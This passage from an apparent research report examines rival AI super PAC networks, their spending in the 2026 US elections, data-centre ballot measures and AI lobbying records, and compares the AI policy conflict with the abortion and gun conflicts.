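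On the accelerationist side, David Sacks backed Innovation Council Action, which planned to score members of Congress on their support for President Trump's AI agenda. The scorecard recalls the cryptocurrency campaign, but a test of loyalty to Trump does little to win over Democrats. The Philadelphia Inquirer called the group a super PAC, while Axios reported that it was registered as a 501(c)(4). Leading the Future's network also acquired a committee, Building the Future, which Gage lists without assigning it to either party.

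Meta built its own network instead of joining Leading the Future, and focused on the states. It began in August 2025 with a committee for California, then added others, including one for Republicans in Texas and one for Democrats in Illinois. Like Leading the Future, the network worked with both parties, but Meta was its only donor and could choose races where state laws threatened its own products. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reported that groups on both sides were putting money into state elections by August 2026.

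### What the copying cost AI safety

Public First needed tens of millions of dollars quickly, and few donors who cared about AI safety had that much. Anthropic gave the first $20 million in February, explaining that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposed to AI safeguards and that few organised efforts existed on the other side (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic gave another $20 million in July. Amodei and five of his employees also gave about $3.2 million to the super PACs in Public First's network, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

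The money changed how journalists described the cause. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) called Bores's district the first battleground for "rival AI companies pushing their own agendas", although safety advocates had spent years arguing that the public needed protection from such companies. Citation Needed repeated the familiar suspicion about Anthropic's business motives and called Public First Action a "dark money" group. That label is hard to dispute because Public First keeps most of its donors secret, even though it demands transparency from AI developers.

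That secrecy also makes it hard to measure how much the group depends on Anthropic. By the group's own figures, Anthropic's two gifts were less than half of what the group had raised by late July. Other donors may therefore have given more in total than Anthropic did, but the public mostly hears about Anthropic because the group won't name the others.

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) treated the first gift as election money. In July, Anthropic (2026) said neither gift could be used to influence any candidate's election. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because a gift that pays for public education frees other donors' money for campaigns.

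The group's programme is also close to Anthropic's. It includes transparency rules, chip export controls and targeted measures against biological weapons and cyberattacks, but not the ban on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute wants. Anthropic's funding may not be the reason, since a bipartisan group would probably avoid calling for a ban anyway. But advocates of a ban have no campaign organisation of comparable size, and a company that builds frontier models would be unlikely to fund one.

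Campaigns against AI industry money in politics could eventually hurt Public First too. The boycott campaign behind QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* gathered more than 50 organisations to ask politicians to refuse support from Leading the Future. The pledge names only that network, but a candidate who refused all money from AI companies would also have to turn down Public First.

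## What did the rival campaign money achieve in the 2026 elections?

There is little evidence that either side's money changed who won a federal race in 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, the most prominent supporter of AI regulation on a ballot that spring. Bores lost, but to another Democrat who supported the same AI law. In November, a candidate's party predicted the result far better than which AI network had backed them. By then many ordinary voters had also joined the dispute, mostly because of data centres and electricity bills.

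### The fight over Alex Bores

Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, ran in the Democratic primary to replace Representative Jerry Nadler in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. He had co-written the RAISE Act, the kind of state law that Leading the Future wanted Congress to override. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that AI super PACs spend money partly to send "a signal to other politicians". If Leading the Future could end the career of a politician well known for writing AI laws, legislators elsewhere might hesitate to write their own. Public First wanted to show that politicians who regulate AI will get help.

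Some of Leading the Future's ads attacked Bores from the left. They linked him to the federal immigration agency ICE through his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the agency. Bores said he had left Palantir because of that work. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was an early backer of Leading the Future.

Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and that Public First spent about $15 million for him. Rogelberg's higher figure of $19 million for Bores includes other groups that favour regulation. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, puts the two networks' combined spending for and against Bores at $21.3 million, a little less than Stan's figures imply. Even this lower figure is more than two-fifths of what the two networks spent in the primaries.

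On 23 June Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, who won 39 per cent of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

Neither network had a clear success. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had polled in single digits before Leading the Future intervened, and that the backlash had brought him within a few thousand votes of winning (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). Josh Vlasto, a leader of Leading the Future, did not claim credit for Bores's defeat. He said the group would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked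 Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026). Kovacevich thought Public First had also failed, because it had wanted to claim that it elected "a vocal AI regulation champion".

Calvin's account is plausible, but little-known candidates often rise during a campaign, and Bores's supporters spent about twice as much as Leading the Future did. Nobody can separate the effect of the backlash from the effect of his supporters' spending. Lasher was also the favourite, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, had put $10 million into supporting him. Bores might well have lost even if no AI group had spent anything.

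The attack may still have frightened other politicians, which was part of its purpose. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, showed no sign of fear. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. He campaigned against AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money, and won his state Senate contest the day Bores lost. But legislators who were frightened would mainly have responded by not introducing bills, and bills that were never introduced are hard to count.

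### What the spending totals count

AI-focused super PACs spent between $72 million and $79 million on federal races. The lower figure, which Gage takes from the news site Transformer's tracker, covers independent expenditures reported by 6 November. The higher figure, from the writer Molly White's tracker Tech Influence Watch, covers 68 House and Senate seats. The figures probably differ because each tracker keeps its own list of AI groups. Both predate the committee reports due by 3 December, but those reports are unlikely to change the totals much because super PACs must disclose large late expenditures within a day or two.

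Larger figures include money that was not spent on federal candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups, which did not spend all of it on candidates. Meta's network had more than $110 million and worked mainly in state elections, which federal trackers leave out. Adding up every committee's payments would also count some money twice, because committees transfer money to each other. Koltai (2026) found in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that $40 million of the roughly $52 million Leading the Future had paid out by late October went to its two affiliates.

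According to Transformer, the accelerationists spent less on candidates than their opponents did. Leading the Future's network and its allies spent $27.9 million, while AI safety and AI populist groups together spent $44.4 million. Leading the Future finished the campaign with more than $20 million unspent.

Transformer's publisher shares donors with AI safety groups, and White has long criticized political spending by technology companies. Their sympathies matter little for the spending figures, which come from federal filings. They matter more for labels such as "pro-safety", which Transformer applies to the populists as well as to Public First.

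The filings also have gaps. According to Bot Mutiny, The Intercept reported that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleged that this broke disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

### The results in November

Leading the Future mostly avoided close races in the general election. Shortly before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance and industry observers told him that the networks had realised how unpopular AI was.

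A group can also achieve a high win rate by backing likely winners. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that the cryptocurrency group Fairshake gives modest support to many candidates who are going to win anyway, which rewards its friends and improves its record. In 2026 it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. CNBC reported in July that 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries, but that is weak evidence of the group's influence if most were favourites.

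The table shows the main general-election candidates whom Gage names for each network. It leaves out Leading the Future's winners in safe seats.

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Won: Jared Moskowitz (Florida 25) | Lost: Darline Graham (South Carolina Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana 1), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina 1) |
| Public First | Won: Manny Rutinel (Colorado 8), Brian Poindexter (Ohio 7), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania 7), Scott Wiener (California 11) | Won: Pete Ricketts (Nebraska Senate). Lost: Carlos De La Cruz (Texas 35), Rhett Marques (Alabama 2), Scott Singer (Florida 25), Alex Mealer (Texas 9) |

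All five Democrats won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th District the networks backed opposing candidates, and Leading the Future's Democrat beat Public First's Republican. Among competitive races, Leading the Future spent the most in South Carolina, where Stan reports that it spent $4.8 million on Graham. Annie Andrews, who called Graham "Data Center Darline," won that race.

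The candidates whom the AI populists opposed all lost. Tomorrow Together opposed six, and Guardrails Alliance opposed five in the general election. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was on both lists, so ten people lost in all. Nine were Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, and his is the only loss that a good year for Democrats cannot explain.

### Did the money decide any of these races?

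Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in 2026, by Gage's account, and at least seven in the Senate. They won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932 (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Roger Marshall, who lost that race, was one of Tomorrow Together's targets. Gage warns that the effect of the populists' money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

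Other political groups provide a rough comparison. PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) calculates how much of each group's general-election spending went to the winning side:

| Group | Spending in decided races | Share on the winning side |
|---|---|---|
| WinSenate (supports Democrats) | $281.5 million | 100% |
| LCV Victory Fund (environmental) | $44.5 million | 97% |
| Defend American Jobs (cryptocurrency) | $72.5 million | 22% |
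| SLF PAC (supports Republicans) | $345.1 million | 3% |
| Americans for Prosperity Action (free-market) | $91.4 million | 2% |

Almost any group that spent heavily against Republicans would therefore have looked effective, whatever its cause. The AI money was also only about 2 per cent of the nearly $4 billion in outside spending that PaidForPolitics counted in primaries and decided general-election races. Even very large sums did not prevent Republican defeats. President Trump's super PAC spent $471 million before the party's heavy losses, according to Political Wire's *Trump's Super PAC Spent Nearly All Its Cash* (2026). White reports that the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, but Brown beat Husted.

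PaidForPolitics also found that the side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races. Donors prefer candidates who already look likely to win, so this doesn't show that money wins elections. A good test would compare districts that were alike except for the AI money. Nobody has published one for 2026, and it would be difficult because the networks chose races for reasons connected to the outcome, looking for friendly incumbents or close contests they might tip.

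The advertisements make it even harder to read the results as a verdict on AI. Koltai studied more than 300 online video campaigns and found that they often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future funded one advertisement praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's affiliates similarly presented themselves as pro- or anti-Trump depending on the audience. Votes won by such advertisements are evidence of voters' views on Trump rather than on preemption.

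The winners know who spent money supporting them, so the money could still influence them in office. An early test will be whether the members Leading the Future supported vote differently on preemption in 2027 from similar members it did not support. Even if they do, the reason may be that the group chose candidates who already agreed with it.

Both networks said they would continue. Public First described the results as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although most of the Republicans it backed had lost too. Leading the Future said that "2028 will show who actually cares".

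### Voters and data centres

Voters were much clearer about data centres. On 3 November they decided 41 local measures in 10 states, and the side opposing development won 40. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that they approved 27 measures restricting or opposing data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counts 47 measures, of which opponents won 46. About 73 per cent of the roughly 260,000 votes were cast for the opponents' side.

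The one exception was only a minor victory for the industry. According to Lundry, about three-quarters of the 430 voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a proposal to require an outside review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. The proposal's wording did not mention data centres.

Places that hold such votes are likely to have unusually strong opposition, but national surveys also found widespread opposition. In exit polls by NBC and CBS, 76 per cent of voters opposed a data centre in their community. In the CBS poll, 62 per cent of Republicans did.

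It is less clear whether this opposition changed many votes for Congress. In NBC's exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but far more said the same about government corruption and the cost of living. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, said in a Newsweek discussion that only 1 per cent of voters in a post-election survey named AI as the issue that drove their vote. In a TrueDot.ai survey that OpenAI paid for, 3 per cent named data centres as the most important issue.

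The wording of the question explains part of the difference. TrueDot asked half its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57 per cent answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33 per cent answered "a lot" or "some". People seem more likely to say an issue influenced them when the pollster assumes it did. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) adds that Republicans who opposed local data centres still mostly voted Republican.

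Candidates nevertheless behaved as though the issue mattered. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026), by a critic of the technology industry, cites an analysis in which Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races aired advertisements against technology companies or data centres. The Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken a hard line on data centres, according to *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026). Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, the Republican who lost, had also become more sceptical of them during the campaign. Politicians in both parties were responding to local anger, and the AI super PACs have not yet shown that they can shift politicians' positions as much.

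### Does this public support AI safety?

These voters only partly share the AI safety movement's concerns. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centres, 23 per cent chose higher electricity bills, 15 per cent harm from AI, 15 per cent strain on the grid and 13 per cent water use. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) similarly lists electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction. A local ban may please people who want AI development to pause, since training needs data centres. But the developer can build in another county or country, and the ban does not make models safer.

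Voters may also be harder to rouse about transparency laws than about a building next door. Lundry found that the measures' restrictive side averaged 79 per cent in votes on a specific project but only 51 per cent in votes on procedures, such as public votes on large developments. The safety plans, audits and incident reports that advocates of transparency laws want are procedures too. The comparison is weak, however, because there were only five procedural measures.

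Some voters supported wider regulation. Buchanan said that when his firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. But people may want a crackdown to protect jobs, children or household budgets. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard voters complain that the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control". They meant control over their own lives, rather than the control over machines that safety advocates worry about losing.

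This makes the new public a useful but uncertain ally for AI safety. Politicians who want to please it have a reason to regulate AI companies, and might accept tests of frontier models as part of a larger bill. But they could also satisfy many of these voters by making data centres pay for their own electricity, without changing the models.

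## Do lobbying and spending records show who moved first?

Lobbying and campaign finance records show who moved first in only parts of the conflict. Lobbying on AI grew fastest in 2023, but ChatGPT's success and the safety advocates' first gains came so close together that yearly totals can't separate their effects. The order is clearer in 2025, when Leading the Future launched within two months of the Senate removing the moratorium on state AI laws, and Public First launched in response three months later. Resentment of President Biden's technology policy seems unlikely to have been a main motive by then, because Andreessen Horowitz spent far more on AI lobbying after Biden left office.

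### What each kind of record can date

Companies that lobby the federal government must report it every quarter, about three weeks after the quarter ends. Anthropic, for example, signed its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June on 20 July. These reports can show when a company first lobbied and when it took up a new subject. According to *a16z spends $1.49M in Washington lobbying, while rivals mostly sit out*, Andreessen Horowitz first listed the annual defence policy bill in the third quarter of 2023.

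Filers report one total for all their federal lobbying, so outsiders can rarely tell how much they spent on AI. Filers name bills and subjects but don't have to say which side they took. In an unusually specific case, the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, found that the American Innovators Network, to which Andreessen Horowitz belongs, paid a firm $10,000 in early 2026 to lobby for preemption. Consultants who only give advice don't have to report. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives the example of Forbes Tate Partners, which helps a defence company with its AI messaging but has not registered to lobby for it, and so discloses no fees.

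California requires employers of lobbyists to report every quarter and name the bills they tried to influence, while New York requires reports every two months. These state reports would be the best records for dating opposition to SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, but the national tallies of AI lobbying use only federal reports.

Super PACs must name their donors, but in a year without a federal election they can wait up to six months. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and first disclosed its donors on 30 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Reports are more frequent in election years, but a committee formed just before a primary may not have to name its donors until after the vote, as IBTimes UK's *A McCarthy-Linked Nonprofit Quietly Bankrolled 'Liberal' Pop-Up PACs* explains.

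Nonprofits such as Build American AI and Public First Action file one tax return a year, without publicly naming their donors. With an extension, a group can file its 2026 return as late as November 2027.

### How many organisations lobbied on AI

OpenSecrets and Public Citizen, two groups that track money in politics, both search federal reports for mentions of AI. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reports that OpenSecrets' count of organisations nearly tripled in 2023, and Tech Edition's *AI companies increased federal lobbying in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025) gives the count for 2024. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) counts individual lobbyists instead.

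| Year | Organisations lobbying on AI | Lobbyists reporting AI work | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 160 | 1,332 | 11% |
| 2023 | 458 | 2,210 | 17% |
| 2024 | 648 | 3,101 | 24% |
| 2025 | More than 500 in the first half | 3,570 | 26% |

The last figure for organisations comes from a Financial Times count, reported in PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025), and was unchanged from 2024. Public Citizen uses a broader definition of AI that includes data centres and self-driving vehicles, and its count of organisations grew from just over 300 in 2022 to more than 1,000 in 2025.

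The number of lobbyists was flat from 2020 to 2022, then rose by 66 per cent in 2023, 40 per cent in 2024 and 15 per cent in 2025. The sharpest rise therefore came before SB 1047 brought investors and founders into politics. It followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but it also came in the year of the pause letter, the statement on extinction and Biden's executive order.

Many of these lobbyists did not oppose AI safety. Tanglis and O'Grady found that corporations and trade associations did 82 per cent of the hiring, but most of the corporate lobbyists worked for industries other than software, such as health care and finance. Some clients wanted protection from AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which seeks stronger copyright rules, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. Part of the growth is relabelling. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress said in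 Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* that if you used to lobby on technology, you have "probably rebranded yourself as an AI lobbyist".

The lobbyists who did oppose regulation were responding to the European Union's AI Act as well as to American safety advocates. ABC News reported in 2024 that most wanted to persuade Washington that fears of AI were overblown and that the United States should not copy the European law.

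### What the main companies spent

Axios has compiled the largest companies' lobbying reports each quarter, from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025) to *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The sums below cover all of each company's federal lobbying.

| Company | 2025 | 2026 | Subjects it listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.8m (Q3) | $7.1m (Q1), $5.99m (Q2), $5.9m (Q3) | Privacy, child safety, AI, energy |
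| Nvidia | $0.62m (Q2), $1.9m (Q3) | $1.25m (Q2) | Chip exports, trade, energy |
| Anthropic | $0.36m (Q1), $0.91m (Q2), $1m (Q3) | $1.6m (Q1), $1.97m (Q2) | Export controls, safety standards, military contracts |
| OpenAI | $0.56m (Q1), $0.62m (Q2) | $1m (Q1), $1.2m (Q2) | Copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $0.65m (Q1), $0.79m (Q2), $1.3m (Q3) | $0.66m (Q1) | Cryptocurrency, tax, AI, the defence bill |

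Anthropic's lobbying spending rose two and a half times in the second quarter of 2025, while the moratorium was before Congress, and the company listed the budget bill's AI provisions among its subjects. In the same quarter, OpenAI's spending rose 11 per cent and Andreessen Horowitz's 22 per cent. Anthropic, the company closest to the safety advocates, seems to have reacted most strongly to the threat, though it was also lobbying on export controls. Its record spending in the first quarter of 2026 had a different cause, at least in part. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) notes that the company's listed subjects included supply chain risk, the issue in its dispute with the Pentagon. According to Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026), Anthropic had also just hired a lobbying firm with mostly health care clients, around the time it began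 selling a health care product.

Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reported that Nvidia's lobbying spending tripled in the third quarter of 2025. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) connects the increase in the company's spending, from $640,000 in 2024 to $4.9 million in 2025, with its efforts to export chips. Safety advocates support controls on those exports, but so do China hawks with no interest in AI safety, so the increase is poor evidence of a countermovement. *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms* puts Nvidia's spending back at $1.25 million by the second quarter of 2026.

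Andreessen Horowitz spent half as much on lobbying in early 2026 as it had the previous summer, but it had not lost interest, since in the same quarter the firm and its founders gave $25 million to Leading the Future, almost 40 times its lobbying total. Meta spent far more on lobbying than the others, and *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that it was still ahead of the other large technology companies in the third quarter. But Meta has so many other interests in Washington that its total is a poor measure of its lobbying on AI.

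The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. It counts spending more generously than Axios does, so its figures don't belong in the table. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told the group that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That is an exaggeration, since Anthropic supports regulation and outspent OpenAI in each of the first two quarters of 2026.

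The safety nonprofits are harder to compare with these companies because Tanglis and O'Grady group them with unions, universities and every other client that is not a business. Together, these clients did only 18 per cent of the hiring in 2025. Lobbying totals also miss other kinds of influence on both sides. They leave out the Horizon fellows whom safety donors paid to work in Congress, because the fellows were not lobbyists. They also leave out access to officials. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports that White House officials regularly telephoned the firm's chief lobbyist, Collin McCune, before calling anyone else outside government.

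### The order of events

| Date | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2022 | Effective accelerationism begins | Accelerationist launch |
| March–November 2023 | Open letters, voluntary commitments, Biden's order, Bletchley summit | Safety gains |
| December 2023 | Ben Horowitz promises to fund pro-technology candidates | Accelerationist launch |
| Early 2024 | Alliance for the Future starts work | Accelerationist launch |
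| 21 May 2024 | California's Senate passes SB 1047 | Safety gain |
| June–July 2024 | Founders' letter against SB 1047; Little Tech Agenda | Accelerationist launches |
| 29 September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Safety defeat |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's order | Safety defeat |
| June 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act | Safety gain |
| 1 July 2025 | Senate removes the moratorium on state laws | Accelerationist defeat |
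| August 2025 | Leading the Future and Meta's California committee launch | Accelerationist launches |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | Safety gain |
| November 2025 | Public First launches | Safety launch |
| December 2025 | Congress leaves preemption out of the defence bill | Accelerationist defeat |

Effective accelerationism came before every policy gain in the table, but from 2023 on, the order of events fits the countermovement theory better. Horowitz made his promise six weeks after the Bletchley summit, and the founders wrote their letter a month after California's Senate passed SB 1047.

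However, the investors set up their AI super PAC, Leading the Future, in August 2025, rather than in 2024, when SB 1047 was close to becoming law. By August 2025, that bill had died and Trump had revoked Biden's order. Congress had also refused to block state laws, New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, and Scott Wiener had added the main safety provisions to SB 53, all within about a month of one another. The timing alone can't show which of these three events mattered most to the super PAC's backers. The events were also closely connected, because state laws were a greater threat once Congress had declined to override them.

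If the backers were responding to the moratorium's failure, they were responding partly to the conservative populists and Republican governors who had opposed it. By the end of January 2026, the super PAC had entered two congressional races, according to NOTUS. In New York it opposed Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor. In Texas it supported Chris Gober, a lawyer for Elon Musk. Gober promised to protect American innovation from Chinese espionage. Opposing Bores suggests a response to AI safety, while supporting Gober looks like an ordinary investment in a friendly politician.

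Who moved first is easiest to tell with Public First, because its founders said they were responding to the industry's spending. Anthropic made its first gift the month after Leading the Future disclosed its donors.

### Four explanations of the timing

**Rising commercial stakes.** If companies were simply protecting a more valuable business, their political spending should have grown steadily after ChatGPT, whatever safety advocates did. Overall lobbying totals fit this pattern well. Bloomberg Government's totals for outside lobbying firms imply that clients paid about $30 million a year for AI work from 2019 to 2022, $85 million a year in 2023 and 2024, and almost $130 million in 2025. These sums are too high because they include the full fee for any report that mentions AI. But rising stakes don't explain who spent the money. Amazon and Microsoft slightly reduced their lobbying budgets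 in 2025, and most rival venture capital firms hardly lobbied, though many also owned shares in AI companies.

Anger at Biden's treatment of technology and cryptocurrency helps explain the Little Tech Agenda and its authors' support for Trump, but it doesn't fit the lobbying that followed. Investors motivated by that anger should have been most active before January 2025 and relaxed once Trump took office. Yet Bloomberg Government found that Andreessen Horowitz paid outside firms $1 million for AI lobbying in 2025, more than three times as much as in 2024. Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on money in politics, dates the industry's heavy political spending to late 2024 and argues that donors were seeking favour with the incoming administration, which sounds more like using an opportunity than acting on a grievance.

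Leading the Future's founders had watched Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, in the 2024 elections and copied it in time for the next ones. That explains why their super PAC appeared in 2025 and not 2024, but not why they thought they needed one for AI.

If the opposition was a response to AI safety, it should have grown after safety advocates' gains, eased off after their defeats, and targeted their best-known allies. The campaign against SB 1047 and the attack on Bores fit this pattern. Andreessen Horowitz's lobbying grew after SB 1047 was vetoed and Biden's order ended, which doesn't fit unless the firm was already worried about the next round of state bills.

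The federal records are enough to reject resentment of Biden as the main cause of what happened after January 2025. They can't show whether commercial stakes or a response to AI safety better explains the activity in 2023, or whether the example of cryptocurrency or the moratorium's failure better explains the activity in August 2025. California's lobbying reports might help more because they name bills. Researchers could check whether companies that hired lobbyists to fight SB 1047 had ignored AB 2930, the broader bill on automated discrimination. If they had, cost would be a less convincing explanation of their opposition to SB 1047.

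### Money that the records hide

Leading the Future announced that its network had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its central super PAC reported only $50.3 million to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Some of the difference may have gone to the network's nonprofit, and some may have been pledged but not paid, since the Brockmans' second $25 million never arrived.

The safety side hides donors too. Axios reported that Public First Action, a nonprofit, gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy, its super PAC for Democrats, in the second quarter of 2026. The super PAC's report lists Public First Action as the source. Anthropic says its gifts to the nonprofit could not be used for elections, so the money must formally have come from other donors, whom Public First Action has not named.

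There is also a dispute about where Leading the Future's money went. On 5 May 2026, Campaign Legal Center filed an FEC complaint against the network's two party committees, Think Big and American Mission (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). Think Big had reported paying 96.8 per cent of its spending, more than $6.4 million, to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission had reported paying 94.4 per cent, more than $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that both companies were registered in Delaware on the same day in 2025, with mail centres as their addresses. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), The Intercept had counted more than $30 million in payments to new Delaware companies by late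 October, and the network gave The Intercept no comment.

Campaign Legal Center argues that the companies exist only on paper and that the committees had to name the businesses that really made the advertisements. Its *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that those businesses may have wanted to avoid publicity for working against AI regulation, or for working with both parties. These are allegations, not findings by the FEC.

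The Delaware companies received money and did not donate it, so the arrangement has little bearing on who moved first, though it makes the network's reliance on consultants from the cryptocurrency campaign harder to check. Unnamed donors to nonprofits are a bigger problem for dating the conflict, because someone could have financed either side years before its super PACs appeared without being named in any public record.

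## How do earlier pairs of opposing movements compare?

The AI conflict shares some features with the American conflicts over abortion, guns, climate change and gay rights, but it does not closely resemble any of them. Abortion is the best case for studying how opponents respond to a victory and move between venues. Researchers can use the gun conflict to study what happens when one side is richer, and the climate conflict to study whether an industry-funded opposition behaves like a movement. The gay rights conflict provides the clearest evidence of a countermovement changing its opponents' language. All four conflicts have lasted for decades, so researchers can see patterns in them that cannot be seen in only four years of AI politics.

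### Abortion

*Before (and After) Roe v. Wade* (Greenhouse and Siegel, 2011) shows that opponents of abortion began organising nationally in 1967, six years before the Supreme Court legalised it throughout the United States in *Roe v. Wade*, although many Americans believe the ruling created their movement. In 1967 states began to allow abortion in limited circumstances, such as rape or a danger to the woman's health. That April the Catholic bishops noted that campaigns for such laws had spread from 12 states to 31 since the previous September. They set aside $50,000 to coordinate the opposition and began funding what became the National Right to Life Committee. After 1970 legislatures stopped passing reforms, although public support was still growing.

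The bishops reacted to reforms that were spreading quickly but still easy to stop. House Republicans were in a similar position when they proposed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws.

*Roe* still affected the conflict over abortion. According to University Faculty for Life, an anti-abortion group, the law professor Randy Beck accepts that the conflict began before the ruling but points out that the ruling grew broader with each draft. A narrower victory might have provoked less opposition. AI safety has not won a victory as sweeping as *Roe*, so it is not yet clear how its opponents would respond to one.

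The later history fits the theory of venue shifting well. *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict* (Staggenborg, 2024) describes how opponents of abortion first asked Congress for a constitutional amendment. When that failed, they turned to state legislatures, the courts and street protest. Some blockaded clinics, and a few murdered clinic staff. Supporters of abortion rights found it harder to mobilise after winning, but these attacks kept giving them something to defend. After the Supreme Court overturned *Roe* in *Dobbs* in 2022, opponents of abortion disagreed about what to do next, and voters in conservative Kansas and Ohio protected abortion rights.

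In 1992, when the Supreme Court upheld *Roe* but allowed more restrictions, both sides said they had lost. Staggenborg thinks they understood that a threat brings in supporters. AI campaign groups have tended to claim victory instead. Public First, for example, did so after the 2026 midterms despite mixed results. A group that relies on a few large donors and wants politicians to respect its power has more reason to claim victories than a group that relies on alarmed members.

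American institutions helped keep the abortion conflict going. *Lessons from Marriage Equality's Success* summarises the sociologist Drew Halfmann's argument that American movements can take their case to legislatures, courts or executives, whichever is friendliest. In Britain and Canada, people cannot easily appeal one branch's decision to another, and abortion is far less contested there. Canada is also federal, so federalism alone does not explain why such conflicts last, though Meyer and Staggenborg's original theory might suggest that it does. Both sides of the AI conflict have the same options in America, where governors, Congress, agencies and judges can all reopen a question.

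The AI dispute differs most from the abortion dispute in what people disagree about. Abortion is largely a moral dispute that few discoveries would settle, whereas people can change their minds about AI when a model does something they had thought impossible. The accelerationists also had no equivalent of the Catholic Church, which could supply local anti-abortion groups with meeting rooms, publicity and recruits.

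### Guns

The gun conflict shows how much steady revenue can matter to a movement. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements*, the study of 55 gun groups from 1945 to 2015, combined data on the groups with news reports, government records and opinion polls. Both sides grew during policy fights and after events that drew attention to guns, but the side with more stable revenue, usually the gun rights side, kept its growth for longer. Gun rights groups depended far less on dramatic events to keep going.

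The National Rifle Association also had a large membership, with about 5 million members by 2012, while the largest gun control group, the Brady Campaign, had about 400,000, according to WGBH's *The Blueprint for Social Movements* (2018). The decline of the big women's federations, which had once campaigned for gun control, partly explains the gap. The Scholars Strategy Network notes that one federation with two million members advocated gun control in the 1930s. Smaller professional groups later replaced the federations.

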